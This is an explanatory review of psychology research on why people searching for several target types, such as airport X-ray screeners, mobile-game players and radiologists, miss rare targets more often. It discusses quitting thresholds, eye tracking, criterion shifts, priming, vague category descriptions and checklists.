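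As a rough estimate under the same assumptions as before, a pair with the single-search sensitivities would reject about 89% of the trays that contain a threat and 24% of those that do not, if both threats are equally common. One person with a d′ of 1.8 and a neutral criterion would reject about 82% and 18%. The pair would miss 11% of the threats instead of 18%, but would send about a third more safe trays to be searched by hand. Part of the improvement comes from the pair saying "present" more often, since their d′ would be 1.95, only slightly above 1.8.

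Using two screeners per image also requires more staff, unless each works much faster. With the coloured squares from 2004, two separate searches took less time than one combined search. With X-ray images, Godwin and colleagues found that each single search was faster than the combined one, but they did not test whether the two single searches together took less time, as they would have to for two specialists to save working time overall.

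One person can also search the same image twice, which avoids paying a second screener but doesn't save time. According to Donnelly and colleagues, people can look for one colour and then switch to another when an experimenter tells them to. Without instructions, they tend to alternate between colours, favouring one at a time. After a switch, traces of the first template can still draw their eyes to objects that are no longer relevant.

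Hong, Maheshwari and Wolfe (2024), in *Advantages and disadvantages of sequential vs. simultaneous search*, had non-experts search simulated breast images for masses and calcifications, two signs of cancer, either together or one after the other. Searching in sequence helped mainly in cases with more than one target, where people often find one and miss another. It reduced these errors from 60% to 22% in flat images and from 67% to 32% in three-dimensional ones. However, it took 20% longer in the first experiment and 28% longer in the second, and people spent the extra time on every case. Hong and colleagues concluded that the usual simultaneous search might be adequate, but that splitting it could prevent errors in some important cases. Neither sign was rare in their experiments, so the results do not show whether a separate search would help people find a type that almost never appears.

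Rarity is also the main difficulty with specialist screeners. A screener who searches only for bombs encounters them no more often than before, and she no longer finds the guns, knives and bottles that used to appear between them. In the single-type blocks of Godwin and colleagues' experiment, bombs appeared on half the trials, whereas a bomb specialist at an airport might never see a real one. She would avoid the dual-target cost but face the ordinary low-prevalence effect.

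Dividing the list by appearance might reduce this problem. One screener could search for all the metal weapons and another for explosives and liquids, so the second would regularly find items similar in colour to a bomb. This would help only if finding bottles often strengthens the search for explosives, as Godwin speculated. For the rare types, he and his colleagues recommended projecting more artificial threats into the X-ray images that screeners inspect.

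## Where the search for the rare type fails

A searcher who misses a bomb either never looked at it or looked at it and did not report it. In the first case, she needs more time or a better order of search. In the second, she needs to recognise bombs better or report them on less evidence.

### Stopping after eight of twelve objects

A quitting threshold applies to the whole display, so it cannot by itself make searchers miss one target type more often than another. Suppose each display contains 12 objects and the searcher always stops after inspecting 8 of them. If she inspects them in random order, she misses a third of the knives and a third of the bombs on average.

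Guidance can make her miss one type more often than another. Suppose four of the objects are blue, and she inspects those first because most of the threats she finds are metal. She now always reaches a knife, but she has only four looks left for the other eight objects, so she reaches a bomb half the time. Even if she recognises everything she looks at, she misses half of the bombs and none of the knives. She also finds fewer bombs than she would without guidance.

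If she inspected all 12 objects, the gap would disappear. A gap of this kind therefore requires both early stopping and guidance that favours the common type. It would also leave a trace, because a record of her eye movements would show that she had never looked at the bombs she missed. Researchers can use such records to split the miss rate into two parts:

miss rate = share never looked at + (share looked at × share of those not reported)

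Two searchers with the same miss rate can miss targets for different reasons. One may never look at 30% of the bombs and fail to report 10% of those she does look at, which gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37%. Another may never look at 10% and fail to report 30% of the rest, which also gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%. Extra time would help the first searcher much more than the second.

Donnelly and colleagues describe how researchers measure guidance and recognition. For guidance, researchers record whether and how soon a person looks at the target, and how many other objects she looks at. For recognition, they record how often she reports a target after looking at it, and how long she takes to do so.

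### Rapid streams of pictures

Experimenters can also prevent early stopping by using *rapid serial visual presentation*, in which pictures replace one another quickly and the computer sets the pace. In four experiments, Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015) asked people to look for a common and a rare target type at the same time. The experiments, reported in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, used two versions of this method as well as ordinary visual search with eye tracking.

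Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) report in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation to the emergence* that rarity hindered both stages of the ordinary search. People were less likely to look at rare targets, and when they did look at one, they took longer to decide that it was a target.

In the rapid streams, participants answered only after the last picture, so they could not end the search early. They still missed the rare type disproportionately often. The example of the 12 objects, where the searcher inspects the blue ones first, cannot explain this result, because she would see every object if they appeared one after another. The extra misses must therefore arise after the rare target has appeared. She may fail to recognise it in the time available, or she may half-recognise it and decide that the evidence is too weak to report. She could also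 stop paying attention before the stream ends, but then she should miss common targets as well.

The streams probably exaggerate the recognition problem. In an ordinary search, someone who is unsure about an object can keep looking at it or return to it later, but in a stream the next picture replaces it. The result shows that failed recognition can produce a gap between the types without early stopping, but not how much of the gap at a checkpoint it causes.

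In everyday life, people also look straight at things without noticing them. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) discuss drivers who fail to see a cyclist and readers who pass over a misspelt word. According to the summary of their proposal in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), a searcher gives each item a limited time and adjusts that limit to the task. If the limit is too short, she moves on before recognising the target. A shorter limit for every item should increase misses of all types, especially the type that takes longest to recognise.

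### Rare targets that people looked at and rejected

In two further experiments, Godwin and his colleagues tracked the eye movements of people searching for two kinds of T among L shapes. One kind appeared on 45% of trials and the other on 5%, so half of the trials contained a target. The two kinds looked different from each other in the first experiment and similar in the second. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes the design.

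Godwin and colleagues report that people first looked at a rare T about as quickly as at a common one. But after looking at it, they were less likely to report the rare T, and slower when they did. People therefore missed the rare T mainly because they failed to recognize it, and less because their attention wasn't guided to it.

Researchers disagree about whether guidance contributed at all. Chan and Chan cite experiments by Godwin's and Hout's groups as evidence that people look sooner at the more common of two targets, provided that the two look different. Godwin and colleagues' own summary of their earlier work mentions no such difference. Chan and Chan's condition is plausible, though, because if two target types share a colour, guidance towards one also guides people towards the other. At a checkpoint, metal weapons and bombs have different colours, so a preference for the common type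 could matter more there than in a search for two similar letters.

The results differ more clearly from those of searches in which all targets are rare. Becker and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Peltier and Becker (2016), in which the only target appeared on 10% of trials and people had never looked at the target in 76% of the misses. This contrast makes sense if people stop early when they find few targets of any kind but keep searching when they find one on every other trial. Adding common targets would then prevent many of the misses caused by stopping early, but not those caused by failing to recognize the target. But the experiments used different displays, so the contrast might partly reflect how hard the items were to find or to tell apart.

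### Moving displays

Becker and colleagues argue that recognition cannot be the whole explanation. Their task had no separate trials. Instead, 24 letter-like shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, and every quarter of a second one shape left and another entered. In their second experiment, participants watched for both Ts and Ls and pressed a different key for each. The researchers divided the session into six-second periods, with one letter appearing in 40% of them and the other in 10%. A second group searched for the letters in still displays of the same shapes, with each display shown for six seconds.

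The final analysis included 73 people with still displays and 42 with moving ones. The reported averages imply these miss rates:

| Display | Common type (40%) | Rare type (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 54.7% | 59.1% |
| Moving | 62.5% | 67.3% |

The gap between the types was about the same in both conditions, although nobody could end the search early in the moving display. The gap was also small, less than five percentage points, perhaps because the rare type was not very rare.

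Chan and Chan found a similar pattern with items that stayed in place but gradually changed colour. When one of two targets appeared less often than the other, participants missed it more often and responded to it more slowly. Becker and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, also with changing colours, in which prevalence did not affect accuracy. Those researchers suggested that the items had spent too little time as targets at either prevalence for a difference to show.

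Becker and colleagues explain their results with a two-stage model of search. In the first stage, the searcher takes in the whole scene roughly, and each item receives a level of activation, which is higher if the item stands out or resembles a target. In the second stage, she inspects only the items whose activation exceeds a threshold. Becker and colleagues propose that rarity raises this *activation threshold*, so that more targets fall below it and the searcher never inspects them. The proposal could apply to moving displays, where people seemed to keep their eyes near the centre and wait for items to drift past, because they would still have to choose which items in that region to inspect.

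The argument has a gap when people search for several types. Becker and colleagues reject the quitting threshold as an explanation for their second experiment because overall prevalence was 50%, so nothing should have lowered the threshold. The same reasoning applies to a single activation threshold. The rare type would fall below it more often than the common type only if each type had its own threshold or the searcher's template for the rare type produced less activation. An activation threshold also does not easily explain the results from rapid streams, at least when they show one picture at a time, because the searcher does not have to choose between items.

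Becker and colleagues did not record eye movements, so they could not tell whether participants had looked at the targets they missed. They also acknowledge that people could have "quit" the moving search by looking away from the screen. The experiment shows that a gap between rare and common types does not depend on pressing "absent", but not whether selection or recognition causes it.

### Three explanations for the unequal treatment

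If people look at a rare target and still fail to report it, they must be treating it differently from a common one. Researchers have offered three main explanations. After the X-ray experiment, Godwin and his colleagues proposed that searchers use a separate criterion for each type and demand more evidence for the rarer one. The psychologists Hon and Tan attribute the misses to the template, which may be weaker for a rare type or take more attention to use. According to the priming explanation, each sighting of a target makes the next one of that type easier to find or recognise, and a rare type is seen less often.

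| Explanation | False alarms for the rare type | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Fewer than for the common type | A reason to expect the rare type |
| Weaker template | As many or more | Practice at recognising the rare type |
| Less priming | No clear prediction | Recent sightings of the rare type or of something similar |

A stricter criterion for the rare type is partly rational. Suppose a searcher must judge doubtful objects, of which half are harmless, 45% are knives and 5% are bombs. She can tell from an object's colour which of the two threats it might be. To maximise correct answers, she should call a blue object that might be a knife a threat if its appearance is at least 1.1 times as likely for a knife as for something harmless (50 ÷ 45). For an orange object that might be a bomb, the ratio should be at least 10 (50 ÷ 5). If she can recognise both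 types equally well, with a d′ of 2.6, these criteria would make her miss 10% of the knives and 34% of the bombs. Her false-alarm rates would be about 9% for knives and 1% for bombs.

A weak template could also raise her miss rate for bombs to 34%. If her criterion for bombs stayed neutral, her d′ would have to fall to about 0.8, and her false-alarm rate would also be 34%. The miss rate would be the same in both cases, but the weak template would produce far more false alarms. Researchers cannot make this comparison in experiments where all target types share a single "present" key.

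Eye movements can also help compare the explanations. Peltier and Becker described recognition as evidence building up gradually towards one of two limits, "target" or "distractor". If a searcher starts closer to the "distractor" limit, she will dismiss distractors sooner and take longer to accept targets. If her template is weak, evidence should build up slowly in both directions, so she should look longer at distractors too. In their 2016 experiment, people looked more briefly at distractors and longer at targets when targets were rare, which favours a bias towards "distractor" over a weak template. But that search had only one target type. In a mixed search, a quick look at a distractor doesn't show which target type the searcher had in mind when she dismissed it.

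### Expecting a target and having seen one before

A person who rarely sees a target has little reason to expect it and has had little exposure to it. The criterion explanation depends mainly on expectation, while the priming explanation depends mainly on exposure. Godwin and colleagues designed their experiment on target repetition to separate expectation from exposure.

Sixteen people searched for a T among L shapes in 640 displays of 16 items. The displays came in pairs, and participants knew when each one was about to begin. One display in each pair contained a T 95% of the time and the other only 5%. Some participants looked for a T of the same colour throughout. The others looked for one colour in the 95% displays and a different colour in the 5% displays. Everyone could therefore learn when to expect a T, but only the two-colour group searched the 5% displays for a T in a colour they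 had rarely seen it in.

Participants in both groups looked at the T equally soon at both rates, but after looking at it, they were more likely to miss it in the 5% displays. The odds of missing it were 2.7 times as high as in the 95% displays in the same-colour group, and eight times as high in the two-colour group. Godwin and colleagues suggested that expectation and repetition might contribute equally, since the effect was about twice as large in the two-colour group on the logarithmic scale they used. If so, each factor roughly triples the odds of a miss.

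These ratios are imprecise because each participant saw only 16 rare targets. According to the fitted statistical model, a typical person in the two-colour group missed about 1% of the common targets she looked at and 6% of the rare ones, compared with about 1.5% and 4% in the same-colour group. If each group had eight people, the rates for rare targets amount to about eight misses in the two-colour group and five in the same-colour group. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that both expectation and repetition matter, but it cannot establish the relative size of their effects.

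The results only partly support the criterion explanation. Each display could contain only one kind of T, so false alarms could be counted separately for each kind. Hits and false alarms both fell in the 5% displays, as they would if people had become more reluctant to report a target. But a stricter criterion should also make people look longer before they accept a rare target. Participants took no longer to report a rare T than a common one in the same-colour group, where only expectation differed, but they took about a third longer in the two-colour group. Repeated exposure seems to speed up recognition in a way that expectation does not.

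The design also makes it hard to draw conclusions about guidance. Before each display, participants saw the target for half a second as a reminder of its colour, which may have restored a template that would otherwise have been weak. They also looked for only one kind of target at a time, whereas a screener gets no reminder and must keep every type in mind at once.

Expectations seem to influence people more when they come from experience than from instructions. Godwin and colleagues note that in earlier studies, symbols indicating how likely a target was on the next trial had only weak effects, whereas feedback after each answer had strong ones. They suggest that people form their own estimate from the targets they encounter, and that a warning can't easily override it. If so, seeing a bomb would affect screeners more than being told to expect one.

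### How long priming lasts

The usual evidence for priming is that people find a target faster when the previous trial contained the same target than when it contained a different one. Wolfe, Suresh and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Priming effects in inefficient visual search* that this effect is real but short-lived in difficult searches.

An effect that lasts for only one trial cannot explain a large gap between the types. In the 2005 tool search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, the most common type appeared on 44% of trials and the rarest on 1%. Assuming a random order, a target of the common type followed another of the same type about 44% of the time. If such a repetition prevented every miss and the two types were otherwise equally difficult, people would still miss common targets in the other 56% of cases as often as they missed rare targets that did not follow another rare one. The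 miss rate for the rarest type would then be less than twice that for the common type. In the experiment, it was almost five times as high (52% against 11%).

Priming could have a larger effect if it accumulated over many trials. Blough (1996), in *Priming during multiple-target search*, found such an effect in pigeons. The birds pecked at one target symbol displayed among several others, and some targets appeared more often than others. In the first experiment, the birds gradually became faster at finding the frequent target over the first 200 to 400 trials. This advantage persisted in the second experiment during sessions without rewards, and in the third when Blough temporarily changed how often the targets appeared.

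Blough concluded that the birds' attention reflected information gathered over long sequences of trials, not conditioning by rewards. Every display contained a target, so the birds had no "absent" response and nothing to gain by giving up early. The experiment is therefore useful evidence that frequency alone can change how a searcher treats a target. But it measured reaction times, so it cannot show whether the birds would have missed rare targets more often. The birds might also have been slower with rare symbols because they needed more evidence before pecking at them, which would fit the criterion explanation equally well.

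If people accumulate experience in the same way, finding one bomb recently would do little to offset months of finding bottles and knives. The priming and criterion explanations would also be harder to tell apart, because finding a type many times over a long period could both strengthen the searcher's memory of it and shape their estimate of how often it appears.

### Attention and practice

Mind wandering may cause many misses when all targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) examined how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. As their title indicates, they consider mind wandering the main cause of the low-prevalence effect.

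Lapses of attention alone would not explain why people miss rare types more often than common ones in a mixed search, since lapses should affect every type alike. They would widen this gap only if recognising a rare type, such as a bomb, took more attention than recognising a common one, such as a knife, as it would if templates for rare types were harder to use. Dewis and colleagues compared different overall target rates and did not mix common and rare types, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

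Studies of practice also suggest that recognition is easier to improve than guidance. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment by McCarley and colleagues in which practice made people much better at identifying threats they had looked at. After practice, people also looked at fewer harmless objects, but they were no more likely to look at the threat. Other training studies found larger gains for bombs than for guns and knives, perhaps because people have more to learn about what bombs look like. Some of the improvement in McCarley's experiment applied only to the images people had practised with, so a screener who has learned to recognise twenty bombs may still fail to recognise one that looks different.

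## Seventy-eight forbidden items in a mobile phone game

In the mixed searches described so far, the rarest target type appeared on at least 1% of trials. Real threats can be much rarer, which makes them very hard to study in a laboratory. In Medical Xpress' *Crowdsourcing with mobile apps brings 'big data' to psychological research* (2014), Stephen Mitroff points out that a target with a rate of 0.1% appears only once in 1,000 trials. The people in Menneer and colleagues' X-ray experiment completed 5,376 trials each, and even they would have seen such a target only about five times. Showing each person 20 cases would take 20,000 trials, or about 28 hours of searching at five seconds a trial.

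Experimenters can spread the trials over more people, but then each person has little chance to learn how rare the rare type is compared with the others. If 100 people complete 1,000 trials each, the group encounters about 100 cases of the rare type, enough for a usable average, but each person encounters it only about once.

Mitroff and his colleague Adam Biggs avoided both problems by using data from Airport Scanner, a mobile phone game made by Kedlin. Between January 2013 and November 2014, the game supplied more than two billion searches from over seven million devices. Mitroff compares this with Jeremy Wolfe's 1998 analysis of one million laboratory trials, which had taken ten years to collect.

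### Searching a bag in Airport Scanner

The player acts as an airport security officer. Bags move across the screen one at a time on a conveyor belt, and their contents look like a simplified X-ray, with semi-transparent objects that can overlap. The player taps any forbidden item, such as a gun, a stick of dynamite, a pair of scissors or an oversized bottle. If she sees nothing forbidden, she can swipe the bag along or, as *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue* explains, let it pass through the scanner by itself. A logbook lists forbidden and permitted items and grows as the player advances.

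Players tap the item they have found, so researchers can calculate a detection rate for each type. They can't match false alarms to types, because when a player taps a harmless pair of headphones, nobody knows which forbidden item she took them for. Experiments with a shared "present" key have the same limitation.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from December 2012 to March 2013 on 78 forbidden items. News reports differ on the number of bags. The Association for Psychological Science gives about 200 million, but Duke University's own announcement and iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening* both give 20 million, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

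Mitroff and Biggs analysed only "elite" players, who had reached the highest of the game's five ranks. Players must search at least 618 bags to reach that rank, and according to iHLS, these elite players had already encountered all 78 items. Half of the bags contained a forbidden item, and a few contained more than one.

### From 92% to 27%

Thirty of the 78 items each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that players found these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags.

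Chance cannot explain a gap of this size. Mitroff says the data contained hundreds of cases for each of the nearly 30 rarest targets. With 500 cases and a detection rate of 27%, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

Mitroff also ruled out a general loss of alertness, because half of the bags contained a target. He concluded that players were sensitive to how often each item appeared and gave the rare ones low priority. The pattern is similar to that in laboratory searches that mixed common and rare types, but the game had much rarer types and a list of targets far too long to hold in mind at once.

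Mitroff and Biggs had no eye-movement data, so they could not tell how often players missed a rare item because they never looked at it and how often they looked at it but did not recognise it.

The overall rate of targets also seems to affect players a little. Callahan-Flintoft, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information*, examined beginners' first bags in the same game. Players who had met more targets of any kind in the previous nine bags found the next target faster and took longer to clear a safe bag. One would expect this if frequent targets raise the quitting threshold. However, response times changed by only a few percent, and the analysis included only correct answers, so it can't show whether misses changed.

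### A logarithmic relationship

Mitroff and Biggs found that detection rates followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. In general form, the relationship is

detection rate = a + b × log₁₀(type prevalence)

where a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. The logarithm goes down by one each time the frequency falls to a tenth of its previous value, so each tenfold fall costs the same number of percentage points, namely b. A fall from 2 to 0.2% therefore does as much harm as a fall from 1 to 0.1%, although the first removes 18 appearances from every 1,000 bags and the second only nine.

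A rough calculation gives an idea of the slope. Suppose that the typical item in the rare group appears in 0.1% of bags and the typical item in the common group in 3%. A line through the two group averages, 27 and 92%, loses about 44 percentage points with each tenfold fall. These are not the constants that Mitroff and Biggs fitted, but they show how such a line behaves:

| Type prevalence | One appearance in about | Detection rate on the rough line |
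|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 bags | 136% |
| 3% | 33 bags | 92% |
| 0.3% | 333 bags | 48% |
| 0.03% | 3,333 bags | 4% |
| 0.003% | 33,333 bags | −40% |

The first and last rows are impossible, since nobody can find more than all of the items or fewer than none. The true curve must flatten at both ends, and a line fitted to the middle cannot show where. In data from the same game later in 2013, the rarest item appeared in 0.078% of bags and the most common in 4.14%. A threat that a screener meets once in 100,000 bags is far below that range. Players would presumably find few such items, but we cannot tell from the fit whether they would find one in five or one in a hundred.

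The fit had an adjusted R² of .92, which means that frequency alone predicted about 92% of the variation in detection rates, after adjusting for the number of constants in the formula. This does not mean that frequency causes 92% of the misses, because anything that varies with frequency would help produce the same fit.

The line is also specific to this game. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner mixed three types of tool, people found only 48% of the tools that appeared on 1% of trials, while players of Airport Scanner found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. The tool photographs were noisy and may have been harder to search. But the most common tool also appeared on 44% of trials, while the most common forbidden item in the game appeared in only about 4% of bags, so a type at 1% was unusually rare among the tools but fairly ordinary in the game. If people prioritize some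 types over others, a type's frequency relative to the rest of the list may matter as much as its overall frequency.

### Familiarity

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher decides which type is rare and can swap the rare and common types for another group, as Godwin and colleagues did with metal weapons and bombs. Mitroff and Biggs had to use the frequencies that Kedlin had chosen to make a good game, so the rare items may have differed from the common ones in ways other than frequency.

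Players may have missed rare items because they didn't know them well. The game introduces its items gradually, so a beginner may miss one because she has never seen it. Restricting the analysis to elite players rules out the simplest version of this explanation, since they had all encountered every item.

However, the players had not seen every item equally often. If frequencies stayed constant, a player who had searched 618 bags would have seen a 3% item about 19 times and a 0.1% item at most once or twice. Most elite players had searched more bags, but the ratio would be the same. Players would also have had less time to practise finding items that were added late.

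The 2005 tool searches suggest that the number of past sightings doesn't fully explain the misses. People who searched 4,000 displays with a tool on 1% of them missed 41% of the 40 tools they were shown. In the first 100 displays of a search with tools on 34%, people were shown 34 tools and missed only 11%. Tools were the only targets in this comparison, so early quitting could account for much of the difference. The comparison therefore weakens the objection about familiarity but doesn't settle it for a search with 78 types.

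*Comparing apples to oranges to bananas* (Siqi-Liu, Siritzky and colleagues, 2024) used about 3.8 billion searches by some 15.5 million players to compare three influences on performance: the bag's contents, including which target it held; the player's past experience, including how often she had met that target; and differences between players. All three had strong effects, and differences between players mattered most. These differences are less of a problem for Mitroff and Biggs's conclusion, because any elite player could meet any item. Weak players would therefore lower detection rates for common and rare items alike, unless they were especially bad at finding rare ones.

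### Visibility

A more serious objection is that the rare items may have been harder to see. Kedlin chose each item's size and colour as well as its frequency. If the designers made the small, pale items rare, players would miss rare items more often even if frequency itself had no effect on them.

The high R² limits this objection but does not remove it. The logarithmic formula leaves about 8% of the variation in detection rates unexplained, and if visibility were unrelated to frequency, it could account for at most that much. Visibility could explain much more only if the rare items also tended to be less visible, in which case part of the apparent effect of frequency would really come from visibility.

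*Rare, but obviously there* (Biggs, Adamo and Mitroff, 2014) followed up this question by considering an item's frequency together with its *salience*, or how much it stands out from its surroundings. As the title indicates, a rare item can still be obvious. A bright object with an unusual outline may catch the eye of a player who wasn't thinking of it, but a thin grey blade among other grey objects will not.

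This fits a view summarised in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*. On this view, people demand more evidence before responding when targets are rare, so they mainly detect the objects that are most visible or most typical of their category. Salience would then matter most for the rarest items, because they have to attract attention without the expectation that helps players find common items that are hard to see. An average of 27% could therefore hide large differences, with players finding some rare items quite often and others almost never.

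Considering salience alongside frequency is sensible, but it only accounts for the differences that researchers think to measure. An item may also be hard to find because it resembles a permitted object or because it looks different when turned on its side. It would be more convincing if the developer showed a grenade often and a pistol rarely to a random half of the players, and reversed the frequencies for the others. If each item was harder to find when it was rare, its appearance could not explain the difference.

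Mitroff told the Association for Psychological Science that his laboratory had repeated the finding several times. If those repetitions also came from Airport Scanner, they confirm that the pattern was not a chance result of a few months' data. But they would have used the same drawings, and the same company would have chosen how often each item appeared, so they could not show whether players missed rare items because they were rare or because of how they looked.

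### The cost of a miss in a game

Players also lost little when they missed an item, and a miss put nobody in danger. The 30 rarest items together appeared in at most 4.5% of bags (30 × 0.15%), so a player who ignored all of them would make fewer than one extra mistake in every 22 bags. Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues explain that players earned bonus points for swiping bags through quickly, which gave them a reason to hurry.

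This time pressure could make players miss more items and concentrate on the common ones. Someone with only a second or two per bag does best to look for whatever appears most often. A screener has more to lose than a player from missing a bomb, and may spend longer on a doubtful bag. But she also has a queue waiting, and most of the forbidden items she finds will be liquids and pocket knives.

The game also differs from a checkpoint in giving players feedback after every bag. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, criterion shifts were larger when participants received feedback. If the same is true for individual target types, the game may exaggerate the gap that would arise at a checkpoint.

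The data are anonymous, so researchers don't know whether several people shared a phone or whether someone was playing on a noisy train. Distraction probably lowers detection rates in general. It would make detection rates depend on frequency only if it lowered them more for rare items than for common ones.

Mitroff and Biggs did not test professional screeners, though Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Relatively Easy to Spot Water Bottles in Airport Scanners* reports that they planned to examine whether trained staff show the same tendency. Until someone tests that, the 27% figure describes experienced players of a game. Airport screeners are more likely to show an effect in the same direction than one of the same size.

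### A rare sign of breast cancer

Mitroff and Biggs compare the rarest items with *architectural distortion*, a sign of possible breast cancer in which the tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern, often without a visible lump. About 0.5% of women screened by mammography have cancer, but this sign appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

Very rare target types also exist in important work, and the overall rate of a disease can hide them. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening examinations would see about 25 cancers but fewer than three architectural distortions. If frequency affects her as it affects the players, she will miss this sign more often than one would expect from the overall cancer rate.

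This does not mean that radiologists overlook 73% of architectural distortions. The rate of 0.05% is lower than that of the rarest item in the later game data, so predicting detection from the fitted line would mean extending it beyond the data. Radiologists have also studied the sign during years of training, and they spend longer on an image than players spend on a bag.

The difference in overall prevalence suggests the opposite. Players found something forbidden in about half of the bags, while a radiologist finds nothing in almost every examination. For her, both the individual sign and cancer as a whole are rare, so she may also stop searching too soon. Frequent targets help to prevent this in the game.

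A radiologist who misses one sign of a cancer may still call the patient back, because the same tumour may also produce a lump or small deposits of calcium. In Airport Scanner, a player who overlooks a pistol gets no second clue that it is there. To find out how much the rarity of architectural distortion matters, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists detect it with how often they detect a more common sign that is equally hard to see.

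## Vague descriptions and a target already found

The rare signs that a radiologist misses are often ones nobody asked her to look for, such as a tumour on a chest X-ray taken to check for pneumonia. When doctors do notice such signs, they call them *incidental findings*. One review counted incidental findings in 24% of a mixed collection of cases, but each kind is much rarer.

Rarity may not be the reason she misses them, though. "Anything else of importance" is a much vaguer description than "pneumonia", so she has only a loose idea of what to look for. She may also find the pneumonia first and then overlook the tumour. Both problems tend to occur with rare targets and can be mistaken for effects of rarity.

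### Three objects and three categories

Researchers cannot ethically change how often incidental findings turn up in a clinic, so they need a laboratory task that produces similar mistakes. Wolfe's laboratory had inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report it, but nobody had asked them to look for one. For *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill designed a task in which people knew about every target and still missed many of them.

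Twelve people memorised three specific objects from photographs, such as a particular rabbit, truck and spoon, and the names of three categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. After passing a memory test, they searched displays of 4, 8 or 16 objects and learned after each answer whether they were right. Half of the displays contained one target. They missed 9% of the specific objects and 27% of the objects from the categories. In other blocks, the same people searched only for specific objects or only for categories. They missed category targets most often in the mixed search, although the difference between this and a search for six categories was narrowly non-significant on a strict statistical test.

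A single quitting threshold for the whole display could explain this result if one type of target takes longer to find. People find specific objects faster, partly because a word guides attention less well than a picture, as *Eye movements reflect expertise development in hybrid search* (2021) points out. If someone learns to give up sooner because she finds specific objects quickly, she will often stop before finding the mask. People also said "absent" slightly sooner in the mixed search than when they were looking for six categories, which fits this explanation.

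However, each category contained 50 different pictures, whereas a specific object looked the same every time. Over the 600 mixed trials, each specific object appeared about 50 times and each picture from a category about once. People may have missed masks because "mask" is a vague description or because they had never seen that mask before, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Rarity and vagueness together

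In their next experiment, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill changed how often the two kinds of target appeared, while keeping overall prevalence at 50%. In one condition, specific objects appeared on 40% of trials and category targets on 10%. In another, each kind appeared on 25%, and in the last, the first condition's rates were reversed. Arranging the miss rates by type prevalence makes it possible to compare specific objects and categories that were equally common:

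| Type prevalence | Specific objects missed | Category targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 25% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% | 37.5% |

People missed both kinds of target more often when they were rarer, and they missed categories more often than specific objects that were equally common. The gap was largest when categories were rare and specific objects were common, with people missing 37.5% of category targets and 5% of specific ones. When categories were common and specific objects were rare, the miss rates (14% and 17%) did not differ reliably, because the rarity of the specific objects offset the vagueness of the categories.

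The pattern is surprisingly regular when measured by the odds of a miss, which are misses divided by hits. At each rate, the odds were about three times as high for category targets as for specific objects. When a target's rate fell from 40% to 10%, the odds rose almost fourfold for both kinds. Rarity and vagueness therefore seem to be separate causes whose effects multiply, and the odds of a miss were about eleven times as high for a rare category target as for a common specific object. Only twelve people took part, so some of this regularity may be luck. The rows also differ in a second way, since one kind always became more common as the other became rarer.

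Many of the target types in the earlier experiments were also categories. "Tool", "bomb" and "metal weapon" each cover many different shapes. If the rare type in an experiment is also the more loosely described one, its miss rate will exaggerate the effect of rarity. Godwin and colleagues' X-ray experiment avoided this problem for metal weapons by comparing groups for whom the weapons were rare with groups for whom the same weapons were common.

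### Reminders, separate answers and a checklist

If people miss category targets because the categories become less active in memory, reminders should help. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) tested this in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*. Category targets appeared on 10% of trials and specific target objects on 40%. In one of three blocks, every tenth trial was a reminder. On these trials, a red box surrounded one object, usually a member of a target category, and the participant only had to say whether it was a target.

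The reminders made no difference. People missed about 30% of the category targets overall, and the data were about five times as likely if reminders had no effect as if they had one. People recognised 98% of the category targets inside the red boxes, so they had not forgotten the categories and could easily tell that a chair was furniture. But when they had to search, they either never looked at the chair or looked at it too briefly to recognise it.

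Nartker and colleagues then reduced the list to one specific object and one category, so that a reminder always concerned the category people were looking for. A new group still missed 26%, even though the single category appeared on 10% of trials, compared with about 3% for each of the three earlier categories. If misses depended mainly on how often each category appeared, the miss rate should have fallen further. People may instead have responded to the ratio of specific to category targets, which stayed at four to one. But the comparison is between two groups of twelve, so it is weak evidence for this explanation.

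Another group had to answer two questions about each display, first about the specific objects and then about the categories. They missed 35% of the category targets and 7% of the specific objects. The second question was meant to prompt a second search, but people spent only about one second on it, compared with just over two on the first. When they reported a category target, they answered almost as fast for large displays as for small ones, which suggests that they had already found it while looking for the specific objects. Because of a programming error, everyone in this group had the same three categories (animals, cars and hats), but they missed all three about equally often.

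Only a complete checklist helped. It listed all six targets beside the display, and people had to click "yes" or "no" for each before continuing. They missed about 18% of the category targets. Nartker and colleagues compared this with the 30 and 35% missed in their earlier experiments, but in those, only half the displays contained a target, and never more than one. With the checklist, 70% of displays contained at least one target and some contained two.

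The last experiment in *How did I miss that?* offers a fairer comparison, because it used the same mixture of displays without a checklist. People missed 36.6% of category targets that appeared alone, but only 3.6% of specific objects. With the checklist, people missed 18.5% of category targets that appeared alone. The checklist seems to have halved the misses, though these were different groups of only eleven and twelve people.

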